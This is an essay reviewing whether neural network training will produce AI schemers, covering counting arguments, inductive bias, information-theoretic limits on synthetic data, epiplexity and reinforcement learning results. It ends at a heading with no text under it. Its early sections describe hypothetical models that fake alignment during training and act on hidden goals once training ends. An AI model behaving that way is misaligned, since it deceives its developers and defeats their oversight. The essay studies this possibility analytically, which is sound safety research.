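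Bayes' theorem is an idealisation of gradient descent, which changes one network step by step and doesn't weigh a list of goals. But if two goals lead to the same outputs on an episode, they earn the same reward, so anything that makes training more likely to end with one of them comes from inductive bias or chance.

D also has to cover all of training, including the early part. Before a model understands that it is in training, a desire for paperclips gives it no reason to collect coins, and training penalises that desire whenever it lowers reward. Carlsmith gives this as one reason for comfort. Another is that a schemer has to do extra reasoning, such as working out that it should play along and checking whether it is time to stop, which may reduce its reward.

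Even a small disadvantage in training could outweigh a very large number of schemer-like goals. Carlsmith imagines 2¹⁰⁰ such goals for every other goal and points out that if each step of gradient descent halves the possibilities, a hundred steps are enough to offset the difference. By the equal-odds result, this works only for steps on which schemers do worse, but they needn't do much worse. If the extra reasoning makes a schemer 1 per cent less likely to produce the rewarded output in each episode, then in the Bayesian idealisation about 6,900 episodes cancel the factor of 2¹⁰⁰.

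Carlsmith compares the extra computation that scheming requires with the main advantage claimed for schemers, which is that with so many goals to choose from, training can pick a very simple one. He supposes that a model has 2⁵⁰ concepts, any of which could become its goal. Pointing to one then takes 50 bits, so at one parameter per bit, a simpler goal saves at most 50 parameters out of a trillion. If a schemer uses 10 of its 10,000 serial steps of computation to decide to play along, that is 0.1 per cent of them, a far larger share. Carlsmith calls this a toy calculation, and it compares two different resources, parameters and serial steps. He offers it to support a judgement he describes as mostly intuitive, that the extra computation outweighs the benefit of a simpler goal.

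### The same argument predicts that networks fail

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024) replied to Carlsmith in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They built a parallel argument for the false conclusion that training should produce a network that overfits, meaning that it fits the training data but fails on new data. The argument is that a network must compute a fairly specific function to do well on new data, while an overfitting network can do almost anything on that data, so there are more networks that overfit.

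Belrose and Pope give the example of a network that learns to add two four-digit numbers from 992 solved problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so by the counting theorem, 19,999^99,999,008 functions fit the training data. They report that the share of these functions that get more than half the other problems right is too small for standard high-precision software to represent. A simple bound puts it below one in 10^184,000,000. Yet networks trained on this task do learn to add.

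Networks can represent functions that fit the training data but fail on new data. Belrose and Pope show this with experiments in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to behave this way. These networks fitted the training data almost perfectly but did no better than chance on the test data, and their weights were often close to those that ordinary training reaches.

This is a decisive criticism of any argument that counts functions. Functions that fail to generalise outnumber those that do by more than 10^184,000,000 to one, so in the formula for groups, the functions that generalise must have an average prior high enough to outweigh that ratio. If the second factor, the ratio of average priors, can be that far from 1 for addition, nobody should assume that it is close to 1 for goals.

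### The principle of indifference

Belrose and Pope trace both counting arguments to the principle of indifference, the same equal-probability rule that Dembski and Marks use to justify a uniform baseline. They say the principle works for dice because people make dice to land on each face equally often. In general, it gives contradictory answers depending on how one divides up the possibilities.

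The philosopher Bas van Fraassen's cube factory, which they mention, shows how. A factory makes cubes with sides of up to 2 centimetres. If every side length from 0 to 2 is equally likely, the chance that the next cube has a side of 1 centimetre or less is 1/2. But we could also describe the cubes by the area of a face, which runs from 0 to 4 square centimetres. The same small cubes have a face area of 1 or less, so if every area is equally likely, the chance is 1/4. By volume, which runs from 0 to 8 cubic centimetres, it is 1/8. We know equally little about length, area and volume, so the principle supports all three answers.

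Goals raise the same problem. "Maximise paperclips" is one goal if we ignore details, but a million goals if we distinguish every size and colour of paperclip. Bob's restaurants and cuisines also differ in their level of detail. The training data don't determine which list of goals to use.

The philosopher Michael Huemer proposes repairing the principle of indifference by applying it only to the variable that explains the others. If the factory's machine sets a side length, we should spread our probability evenly over lengths, because the length determines the area and the volume. Belrose and Pope don't accept Huemer's view, but they think many people who worry about scheming rely on something like it. If a model had a distinct "goal slot" whose contents drove everything it did, the goal would be the variable that explains the rest. We could then spread our probability evenly over goals without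 doing the same over functions, and the comparison with overfitting would fail.

### Whether models have goals apart from their behaviour

Belrose and Pope therefore argue that there is no such slot. In their view, which they call goal reductionism, a trained model has a collection of learned habits that different situations trigger, and people who talk about its goal are summarising the resulting behaviour. They add that a separate, general-purpose engine for achieving goals would be inefficient, since it would have to retain information that matters only for goals the model doesn't have.

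They also doubt that we could learn much from an explicit internal objective. They imagine a hospital system in which a language model proposes plans for an operation and a second network picks the plan least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. Given a vast number of proposals, they say, the system would find plans that happen to get extreme scores from the second network, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating. It still would not start blackmailing the hospital to prevent lawsuits.

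Their other example comes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who argued that natural selection cannot determine whether a frog aims at flies or at small black dots, since in the frog's usual surroundings snapping at either catches the same flies. Fodor saw this as a problem for the theory of natural selection. Belrose and Pope think it shows only that the frog has no precise inner aim to determine. In their view, selection just has to produce an animal that behaves well in the situations it is likely to meet.

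This answers a question about inner aims but leaves it uncertain what a model will do. Anyone can observe whether the frog snaps at lead pellets released near it, whatever they believe about its mind. A learned objective is likewise a matter of what a model does, so it requires no goal slot. Belrose and Pope themselves list as an open question which patterns in the training data will have the most influence in unfamiliar situations.

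Goal reductionism is a stronger objection to the scheming argument in particular. A schemer needs a stable goal that extends beyond training and a plan to achieve it, and a bundle of habits may contain neither. Carlsmith grants that scheming would be a much stranger hypothesis if models had goals only in a very thin sense. But he points out that people have explicit goals that explain their actions, as when someone buys a ticket because they want to go to New York, and that models could come to work similarly.

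### Replies about overfitting

Belrose and Pope also apply the overfitting parody to the hazy argument: there are many ways to overfit, so overfitting should have seemed likely, but it rarely happens. Carlsmith answers that it should have seemed likely to anyone who knew nothing about how networks behave. Suppose Bob's city has far more cinemas than golf courses, but we learn that he went golfing last week. It was reasonable to give the cinema a good chance beforehand, and we now know that he likes golf, but we still know little about where he eats.

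That is a fair account of reasoning under ignorance, but it leaves the hazy argument with little force. Counting has already failed once on the scale of 10^184,000,000 to one, so we can no longer infer how probable scheming is from the number of scheming goals. That number is only a reason to keep considering the possibility until there is better evidence.

Carlsmith also asks what the success of networks is evidence for. If training avoids overfitting because it favours functions with some property, then Belrose and Pope need to show that schemers lack that property. A schemer can behave the same way on training and test data, because it can pursue one goal consistently in both. If the property is simplicity, some people think it favours schemers.

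Others deny that the parody works at all, because it counts functions rather than the ways of building a network. Evan Hubinger, first author on *Risks from Learned Optimization*, made this reply in the discussion of the essay, and Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, later developed it. Suppose that 1,000 bits specify a network. If a general rule for addition fixes 200 of them, the other 800 can take any values, so 2⁸⁰⁰ networks compute the rule. Storing every training answer might fix 900 bits, which leaves only 2¹⁰⁰ networks, even counting every choice of arbitrary answers to the other problems. By this count, far more networks generalise than memorise, which correctly predicts that training finds one that generalises.

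This rescues the counting argument by making it equivalent to a prior that favours short descriptions. The argument then depends on whether scheming fixes fewer bits than its alternatives. Byrnes suggests that it does, because "the goal is", followed by whatever random content comes next, is a shorter specification than "the goal is helpfulness". But this assumes a slot that random content can fill and a planner that can pursue whatever the slot contains, which Belrose and Pope deny. Byrnes does assume a powerful AI that can already plan and deceive, and he agrees that the argument provides negligible evidence if such scheming is not a realistic possibility for other reasons.

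Thorstad also criticises Alexander Turner's 2021 theorem about the power-seeking tendencies of "most" reward functions. Turner himself now considers counts of this kind, including his own, irrelevant to what deep learning produces. He thinks a sound version would have to estimate what share of a real network's weight settings lead to scheming, allowing for the many settings that compute the same function. Nobody has done that, and Hubinger agrees that it is hard to connect a realistic prior over weights to something like deception. But Turner says he isn't arguing that alignment is easy, and he sets aside training that deliberately makes models autonomous and goal-directed, which developers now do routinely.

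### Accuracy and intended goals

Belrose and Pope write that deep learning is strongly biased toward networks that "generalize the way humans want", since otherwise it would have no economic value. The success of networks supports only the narrower claim that deep learning is biased toward networks that are accurate on new test problems. A test of addition can check whether a network generalizes as intended because each problem has only one right answer. But in a new maze with a red door, an agent whose goal is to reach doors and an agent whose goal is to reach red things both pass, so a bias toward accuracy on such tests is compatible with either goal.

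*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* similarly notes that training's inductive biases favour simple goals "but not necessarily desirable ones". An unintended goal may be a simple explanation of which actions earned reward. If human raters sometimes reward convincing falsehoods, "be convincing" fits the rewards better than "be truthful", so the training data favour the wrong goal.

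A commenter on the essay gives an example in which counting wrong guesses is misleading. If a coin comes up heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, almost all guesses about its bias are wrong, but we can still be confident that its chance of heads is close to 0.6 because the tosses rule out most of the wrong guesses. This reasoning doesn't extend to goals that fit the training behaviour equally well, because no amount of the same data rules any of them out.

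### Counting minds and counting proteins

Gyges compares the case for AI doom with creationist arguments about proteins. Creationists count the possible sequences of amino acids, observe that only a tiny fraction work, and conclude that evolution could not have found one. Gyges objects that evolution proceeds in small steps, each of which keeps what works, and that working proteins tend to resemble one another. Similarly, developers don't draw minds at random, because they build each model from human data and from what they learned from earlier models.

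The comparison fits the remark about randomly generated utility functions, and it exposes the mistake Dembski and Marks make in measuring an evolving system against blind search. It fits Carlsmith's argument less well. Natural selection finds working proteins because organisms with broken ones leave fewer descendants, and training similarly removes models that earn little reward. But Carlsmith counts only models that earn high reward, and reward can't distinguish between models that earn the same amount.

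Gyges's better argument is that the data come from humans and contain a great deal of information about what people value. A model can hardly become capable without learning much of it. However, as Carlsmith notes, a schemer also needs a detailed understanding of what its developers want, because it has to satisfy them during training. So human data will teach a model about human values, but we need further evidence to conclude that the model will adopt them.

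Carlsmith has since found some of this evidence encouraging. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, written shortly before he took a job at Anthropic, he argues that even if today's models behave well because of a mix of strange drives, they already generalise fairly well to new situations, and more powerful models might too. He also questions whether the drives would be that strange, since pretraining on human writing may give models many human-like motivations.

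### From underdetermination to a forecast

Nobody in this dispute has refuted the claim that training data alone leave the goal open. The counting theorem guarantees that, for any input outside the training data, the functions that fit the data are split equally among the possible outputs. The equal-odds result applies to two goals that differ only on such inputs. Neither result gives the probability of any goal, so forecasting which one a system will learn requires evidence about the inductive bias.

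This applies to optimistic forecasts too. Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming will emerge spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less. Refuting a counting argument cannot by itself justify a figure that low, because it only removes one reason to expect scheming. Most of the support has to come from claims that Belrose and Pope make only briefly. They say, for example, that deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would struggle with the chains of reasoning that scheming requires. They also say that networks favour functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change little, while a schemer must change its behaviour drastically on a subtle cue. These are testable claims about the bias. The first has become less persuasive now that models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, so the depth of the network no longer limits how many steps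 they can take.

*Alignment via Generalization* (2026) examines what it would take to guarantee that a model meets requirements its developers never tested. It treats each requirement as a "proxy", which consists of a loss function, a distribution of examples and a threshold for acceptable loss, and analyses how many proxies a learner must be trained on to do well on a wider family of them. Any such guarantee depends on assumptions connecting the training proxies to the others in the family. In the maze example, developers could sample door colours at random and get a guarantee for new colours drawn in the same way. That guarantee would not cover an agent that behaves differently once it detects that training has ended, unless the developers could also justify an assumption connecting its behaviour before and after that point.

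## Whether computation can add capabilities that the data lack

Training data may limit what a model can do even if they don't determine its goal. Two theorems seem to set such a limit, because they show that computation adds no information to the data it starts from. Taken at face value, they imply that a model gains nothing by training on text it wrote or games it played against itself.

### Two theorems about processing

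The data processing inequality concerns a fact W, some data X that depend on W, and a result Y that someone computes from X without consulting W again:

I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W)

Here I is mutual information, the average number of bits by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose W is the result of a fair coin toss and a witness reports it correctly 90 per cent of the time. The report carries about 0.53 bits of information on the toss. Translating the report, summarising it or feeding it to a neural network cannot increase that amount.

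Kolmogorov complexity obeys a similar rule. For any program f and input x,

K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c

where c is a small constant. The output of a short program is therefore hardly more complex than its input. The first billion digits of π look patternless, but a short program prints them, so their Kolmogorov complexity is tiny.

A model computes synthetic data from its weights, which came from earlier data. By the data processing inequality, the synthetic data carry no more information about the world than the earlier data did. In self-play, the rules of the game, the training program and a random seed determine the trained network, so it is hardly more complex than those three together. Ebtekar and colleagues likewise state that no algorithm can generate information about the data it has to predict.

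This reasoning is correct for some questions. In the maze example, the training mazes with red doors contain no information about whether the developers meant "reach a door" or "reach something red", so a million synthetic mazes computed from them contain none either.

### AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program that DeepMind described in 2018, is a harder case for the theorems. It learned chess from the rules alone, with no human games, and became stronger than any person. Its network started with random weights, so its estimates of which moves to consider and who was winning were useless. The program then played against itself, using the network to guide a search through possible continuations. The search usually found better moves than the network did alone, so training adjusted the network to predict the search's choices and the game's eventual result. This made the next search stronger, and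 the cycle repeated.

In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) ask where the information in AlphaZero's weights came from. The rules of chess fit in a few hundred bytes and the training program is short, but the network has tens of millions of parameters. By Kolmogorov's measure, the weights contain almost no information beyond the rules, because rerunning the program from the same seed would reproduce them.

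Even a perfect chess strategy has a tiny Kolmogorov complexity, because a short program could search every continuation to the end of the game, though no real computer would ever finish the search.

Finzi and colleagues conclude that both theorems assume an observer with unlimited computation. Such an observer gains nothing from AlphaZero's training because it could already derive perfect play from the rules, whereas a player with limited time gains a great deal. In Dembski and Marks's terms, the rules supply active information, but AlphaZero found its openings and tactics without anyone supplying them.

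### Epiplexity

To measure what a limited observer can learn, Finzi and colleagues consider every program P that runs within a time limit T and assigns probabilities to possible datasets. Using P to store a dataset X costs, on average,

|P| + E[log₂(1/P(X))]

bits, where |P| is the program's length and the other term is the cost of encoding the data with its help. Let P* be the program with the lowest total. Its length is the *epiplexity* of X, short for "epistemic complexity". The remaining cost is the *time-bounded entropy*. Epiplexity measures the structure that the observer can extract, and time-bounded entropy measures what remains unpredictable.

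A million coin tosses have a million bits of time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, because no program can predict them better than guessing. A million alternating zeros and ones have very little of either.

Both quantities can increase through computation. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a long string that no efficient program can distinguish from coin tosses. If the seed has 256 bits and the output has a million, the output's Shannon entropy is still at most 256 bits. But as Finzi and colleagues prove, its time-bounded entropy is close to the maximum for observers limited to polynomial time, meaning that their running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. (Strictly, the theorem describes what happens as seeds get longer.)

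These proofs assume that one-way functions exist. A one-way function is easy to compute, but no efficient method can reverse it with more than a negligible chance of success. Modern cryptography depends on the same assumption, which nobody has proved.

The result about pseudorandom generators shows only that computation can create unpredictability, which gives a model nothing to learn. The proofs about structure are much weaker. If one-way functions exist, some datasets have an epiplexity that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of their length, so doubling the length may add only a fixed number of bits. Finzi and colleagues call this a very modest amount, far below what they see in natural data. They conjecture, but don't prove, that a program's length places no general limit on the epiplexity of its output. The case that computation creates learnable structure therefore rests mainly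 on their experiments.

In one experiment, networks received a row of 64 cells, each on or off, and had to predict the row 48 steps later. At each step, a rule sets a cell's next state based on its own state and those of its two neighbours. These three states have eight possible combinations, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Rule 15 produces repetitive patterns, which the networks learned quickly and which gave them little to learn. Rule 30 produces apparent noise, and the networks made no progress on it. Under rule 54 they kept improving with more computation, and the epiplexity was by far the highest of the three. Each rule takes only eight bits to write down, so the differences came from running the rules.

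In another experiment, a network had to predict the row after four steps of rule 30 with up to five of the 32 starting cells hidden. With h cells hidden, the loss settled at h bits, the lowest value possible. The computation needed to reach that loss grew exponentially with h, as it would if the network were testing all 2^h ways to fill in the missing cells. The program that generated the data contained no such procedure, because it had all 32 starting cells and deleted h of them.

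Finzi and colleagues also trained networks on five billion characters of recorded chess games. One version of the data listed the moves and then the final board, and the other put the board first. Reordering adds no Shannon information, but working out the moves from the final board is harder than working out the board from the moves. The board-first data had higher epiplexity. After brief extra training, the network trained on board-first data judged who was ahead more accurately than the one trained on moves-first data, but it solved tactical puzzles no better.

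With enough computation, this kind of structure can disappear again. When Finzi and colleagues let networks write out every fourth step of rule 54 on the way to step 64, epiplexity dropped abruptly above a certain computing budget, probably because the networks had found the short rule itself. Epiplexity therefore depends on both the data and the observer, and it doesn't measure whether the structure is useful for any particular task.

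### Training on a model's own output

Extra computation cannot supply facts about the outside world that the data lack. Suppose someone measures the heights of 100 people, fits a bell curve, draws 100 new heights from that curve, fits another curve to those, and keeps repeating the process. With 100 samples, the standard maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is 1 per cent too small on average. After 100 rounds the expected variance is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, of the first curve's. After 500 rounds it is below 1 per cent, and the very tall and very short people have disappeared from the simulated data.

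Researchers call the corresponding decline in generative models *model collapse*. According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), it typically appears within a few generations if developers add too little fresh real data, and it is inevitable if they train on synthetic data alone. Each generation has access to the original data only through the previous generation, so by the data processing inequality, information about the original data cannot grow from one generation to the next.

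The known remedies bring in information from outside this chain. One is to keep the original data and add synthetic data to it. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that collapse is unavoidable when synthetic data fully replaces real data, but finds that keeping even 1 per cent real data changes the outcome qualitatively.

Another remedy is to check the synthetic data and discard the bad examples. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) analyses this for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship. Retraining on the filtered data can improve or degrade the model, depending on the number of synthetic examples and on the verifier's strictness and bias. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) studies how an external check can make self-generated examples useful without additional real ones. These results concern very simple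 models, and the verifier must have information that the model lacks.

*SynthSentry* (2026) points out that the remedies assume that the developer controls the training loop, knows which model generated the data, or has correct labels. A developer who collects text from the web may have none of these advantages.

AlphaZero trained entirely on its own games and did not collapse, because the rules determine the result of every game. They serve as an error-free verifier that takes almost no compute to apply. Mathematics and programming allow similar checks, since software can compare an answer with the known one or run a program against tests.

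### Reward as an information budget

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses such checks to train language models. The model attempts a problem, and the training software rewards it if the answer passes. A pass/fail reward carries at most one bit per attempt. If the model passes with probability p, the average is

h(p) = p log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) log₂(1/(1 − p))

This is one bit when p = ½, about 0.08 bits when p is 1 per cent, and about 0.00002 bits when p = 2⁻²⁰.

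One bit per attempt is very little, since an attempt may run to thousands of words and a single word of pretraining text can carry three bits. But reinforcement learning needs fewer bits to select a behaviour that pretraining has already made more likely than to specify one from scratch. If pretraining has given the behaviour a prior probability of 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million, 20 bits are enough to select it.

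Training runs have far more than the 20 bits needed for the one-in-a-million behaviour. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter model for 450 steps, using 128 problems per step and eight attempts at each. The resulting 460,800 rewards carry at most 58 kilobytes of information, which is tiny compared with the size of the model but about 23,000 times those 20 bits.

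The practical obstacle is that the model must first succeed. At a pass rate of 2⁻²⁰, the first success carries 20 bits, but it takes about a million attempts on average to get one. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, show what happens before then under GRPO, a widely used algorithm. GRPO samples a group of answers to each problem and gives each answer an "advantage":

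advantage = (reward − group average) / (group standard deviation + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If every answer in the group fails, every reward equals the average, every advantage is zero, and the rewards for that problem teach the model nothing. With groups of eight and a pass rate of 2⁻²⁰, only about one group in 131,000 contains a success.

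Self-play in chess largely avoids this problem. One side often wins even when both play badly, so AlphaZero had results to learn from at the start. A language model attempting a task far beyond its ability has no equally weak opponent to beat, so it may have no successes to learn from.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Researchers use pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts, to test whether computation can add capabilities that the data lack. A higher pass@1 means the model is more reliable, while a higher pass@256 suggests that it can solve problems it previously could not.

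Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. In the 450-step run, they trained on 2,000 competition problems and tested on 821 others from the same collection and on MATH500, a standard set of 500 problems:

| Problems | pass@1 before | pass@1 after | pass@256 before | pass@256 after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training problems | 9.9% | 42.5% | 67.2% | 64.3% |
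| New problems, same collection | 10.2% | 28.3% | 69.1% | 63.9% |
| MATH500 | 34.5% | 76.3% | 96.2% | 95.4% |

The trained model was far more reliable, but with 256 attempts it solved slightly fewer problems than the original. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school competition, a different trained model solved 19 with repeated sampling, while the original solved the same 19 and four more. To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems the models had solved and found at least one correct line of reasoning for most of them. They conclude that current methods make a model better at finding solutions it could already produce but don't give it new ones.

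Training on a stronger model's worked solutions, by contrast, raised the success rate at every number of attempts. This difference is expected from the information budget, because a worked solution provides every step, including steps the model would almost never have generated, while a reward only scores what the model already wrote.

Two studies from autumn 2026 partly support Yue and colleagues. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got right only after reinforcement learning. Given up to 64 attempts at each problem, the original model also solved all 29. But these problems were fairly easy for the original model, which solved them in 23.5 per cent of single attempts, and the study also found that longer training can modestly improve reasoning.

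Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked for the choices that reinforcement learning changes in a model. The training raised their four-billion-parameter model's pass@1 on 120 AIME problems from 10.0 to 19.3 per cent. They then had the original model write the answers, but used the trained model's next token wherever the two models' top choices differed. This replaced only about 4 per cent of tokens and recovered 90.5 per cent of the improvement. Just making the original model begin with "Alright", as the trained model habitually did, recovered 35 per cent.

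Intervening on only 4 per cent of tokens does not show that the original model already had nearly all of the ability. The answers averaged about 6,200 tokens, so 4 per cent is roughly 250 interventions per answer, each of which redirects the rest of the answer. Similarly, a chess player who received a grandmaster's advice on 4 per cent of moves might play much better, but the improvement would depend on the grandmaster's skill.

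Other experiments, however, suggest that reinforcement learning can add capabilities that the original model lacked. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA, in *ProRL* (2025), trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on a broad mix of tasks, including logic puzzles. The trained model could do some tasks that the original failed no matter how often they sampled it. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that, on AIME problems, a trained 7-billion-parameter model lost its advantage over the original at large k, but a 32-billion-parameter model kept it. Model size alone can't explain this difference, because Yue and colleagues saw the original overtake a trained 32-billion-parameter model on the same competition.

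*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a mechanism by which practice on easy steps could produce new abilities. Suppose a problem requires five steps and a model gets each right 30 per cent of the time. If the steps are independent, it solves the whole problem with probability 0.3⁵, or about 0.24 per cent. If training on the steps alone raises the success rate per step to 70 per cent, the probability rises to 0.7⁵, or about 17 per cent, even though the model has never practised the whole problem.

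To test this, they invented four algebraic systems, so that the models could not have memorised the answers. In one, each state is three letters, and combining two states means adding their letters position by position, with A as 0 and the alphabet wrapping round after Z. For example, combining A,C,Z with B,B,C gives B,D,B. They trained models only on single operations and tested them on chains of two to five. Of the tasks that a model had failed in all 128 attempts before training, 22.6 per cent became solvable at least one time in eight. The average success rate on those tasks was about 60 per cent. Some models got worse at single operations they had previously mastered.

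Whether these count as new abilities depends on how many failed attempts are taken to show that a model lacks an ability. Wang and colleagues treat a task as beyond a model if the model fails it 128 times in a row. But a model with a 0.24 per cent chance of success on each attempt has a 27 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 128 attempts, and a 92 per cent chance in 1,024. Yue and colleagues sampled some models 1,024 times, and might have classed the same ability as already present. They acknowledge that random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution, given an astronomically large number of attempts. If "already present" means only "has a probability above zero", then every text a model could write is already present.

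Much of the disagreement goes away once we ask how small a probability training can raise, and by what means. The experiment with algebraic systems shows that training can do this through steps that succeed often enough to earn reward. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) finds gains in pass@128 only when pretraining has left room for improvement and the training problems are difficult but still within the model's reach. That fits the results on failed groups, because a model earns no reward on problems that are too hard and has little left to learn from those that are too easy.

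Cai and colleagues tried to help models solve harder problems. In each of three rounds, they measured which problems a model could solve in 256 attempts, chose 20 near the limits of its ability, and briefly trained it on a teacher's solutions to them. They then applied reinforcement learning. Across five models, ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the average pass@256 by 0.5 percentage points, while their method raised it by 9.8 points. The teacher supplied outside information, so the models were not teaching themselves. But the amount was small, and it helped because it made success possible on problems where the models had no successes of their own to learn from.

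### Proofs of open problems

All of these studies used models far smaller than the best current ones, which have produced results that nobody could have put in their training data. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI (October 2026) published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The models found the proof on October 18, and a version in the proof-checking language Lean followed the next day.

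The proof adds almost no information by Kolmogorov's measure. A short program could list all possible texts in order of length, check each with a proof checker, and stop at the first that proves the conjecture. Given the axioms and the statement, the shortest proof is therefore hardly more complex than the checker. The conjecture still stayed open for 35 years because no one can run that program for long enough.

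An AI model helped to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which is another case where checking an answer is easier than finding it. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), Terence Tao noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it.

These models learned from an enormous amount of human mathematics and probably combined known techniques, as human mathematicians do. This suggests that they needed the data, but a correct proof that appeared in none of the data still refutes the claim that a trained system can produce no more than its data contain. The claim survives only if "contain" covers everything that follows from the data by any amount of reasoning. An axiom textbook would then already contain every theorem, and the claim would put no practical limit on what a model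 can do.

The proofs do not settle the dispute about reinforcement learning, because they don't show how much of the models' success came from pretraining, how much from rewards, and how much from computation used while working on the problem. But saying that the pretrained model could already have written a long proof by chance would mean little.

A model that reasons from fixed, consistent axioms cannot prove some mathematical facts, however much computation it uses. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin proved in 1974 that for any consistent formal system there is a number L such that the system cannot prove, for any particular string, that its Kolmogorov complexity exceeds L, even though nearly all long strings have a complexity far above L. According to Finzi and colleagues, L is often no more than a few thousand bits. To prove that a particular string's complexity exceeds L, the model would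 need a new axiom.

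## Which functions neural networks favour, as measured

Several of the arguments so far depend on a network's inductive bias. Researchers can measure this bias directly in small networks by drawing the weights at random many times and recording which function the network computes each time.

### The parameter-function map

In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) study the parameter-function map, which links each setting of a network's parameters to the function the network then computes. Many settings lead to the same function. For example, a ReLU, a common kind of unit, passes on a positive input unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Doubling all the weights into a ReLU and halving all the weights out of it therefore leaves the network's function unchanged.

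Some functions correspond to far more parameter settings than others, so drawing parameters uniformly does not draw functions uniformly. The probability P(f) that randomly drawn parameters compute f is the network's prior before training.

Valle Pérez and colleagues measured P(f) for a network with seven binary inputs and one binary output. There are 2⁷ = 128 possible input combinations, so each function is a list of 128 outputs, and there are 2¹²⁸ functions, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. The network had two hidden layers of 40 ReLUs and about 2,000 parameters, and could compute almost any of these functions. They sampled the network's parameters up to 10 billion times. If all functions were equally likely, the chance of seeing any function twice would be below one in a quintillion.

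In fact some functions turned up again and again. Their frequencies closely followed Zipf's law, under which the second most common item is half as common as the first, the third is a third as common, and so on. Here the law is

P(f) = 1 / (rank of f × ln 2¹²⁸) ≈ 1 / (88.7 × rank of f)

Under this law, the most common function gets about 1.1 per cent of the draws and the hundredth most common gets about 0.011 per cent. If the law holds for every function, the most common is 39 orders of magnitude more probable than the least common, though 10 billion draws can test only the first ten or so of those orders.

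The common functions were all simple by a Lempel-Ziv measure, which is based on how well a standard compression method shortens a function's list of 128 answers. A follow-up, *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019), found, for example, that among functions that answer yes to exactly half of the inputs, the seven most common each copy one of the seven input bits and ignore the rest.

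### An advantage of 121 bits

Suppose a function turns up in 1 per cent of random draws. A uniform choice among all the functions would pick it with probability 2⁻¹²⁸, so its advantage is

log₂(0.01 / 2⁻¹²⁸) = 128 − 6.6 ≈ 121 bits

This is active information in Dembski and Marks's sense, and the network has it before any training. A learner with a uniform prior would need all 128 labels to identify the function. With the network's prior, the labels need to supply only the remaining 6.6 bits.

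This function's advantage comes from the network's layered structure and the distribution of its random weights. Nobody put the function into the network, and the same structure and distribution favour a great many others. By Zipf's law, the thousandth-ranked function still has an advantage of about 112 bits.

Favouring some functions makes others less likely, as the no-free-lunch theorem requires. If Zipf's law holds throughout, about 1.1 per cent of all functions are more likely than under a uniform choice, and together they account for about 95 per cent of the draws. The remaining functions account for the other 5 per cent. Because there are so many of them, the reduction in each one's log-probability relative to a uniform choice is small, at most about 6.5 bits.

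### Weakening the bias

Untrained networks' preference for simple functions might have little to do with how trained networks generalise. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) tested the connection by varying the strength of the preference. They again used seven binary inputs, but with ten layers of 40 tanh units, which have a smooth S-shaped response. Drawing such a network's starting weights from a wider distribution weakens its preference for simple functions.

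These networks were trained on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no errors, then tested on the other 64. When the target function was simple, networks whose starting weights had a standard deviation of 1 made far fewer errors than networks with a standard deviation of 8. When the target was very complex, both did badly. A learner that chose uniformly at random among all functions that fit the training data did no better than chance, as the counting theorem implies.

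Mingard and colleagues estimate that even the weaker bias made the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times (83 bits) as likely as the average function. It still failed because the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If each has a prior of about 2^(−K), the two effects cancel and all levels of complexity are about equally likely, which is what the researchers found at a standard deviation of 1. If the prior falls only as 2^(−0.8K), functions of complexity 100 are, as a group, 2¹⁰ (about 1,000) times as likely as functions of complexity 50. In the counting argument, the odds between groups of goals also depended on the number of goals in each group and their average prior, so a bias towards simple goals could likewise exist and be too weak to matter.

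Mingard and colleagues also used the random draws to predict the complexity of the functions that gradient descent would find. They multiplied the prior for each level of complexity by the chance that the best functions at that level would fit a training set of a given size. The prediction matched the main trends in the actual results.

The networks trained on images were too big for the full prediction to be calculated. But test errors again rose as the distribution of starting weights widened, both with 1,000 handwritten digits from MNIST as training data and with 5,000 photographs from CIFAR-10.

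### Random search and gradient descent

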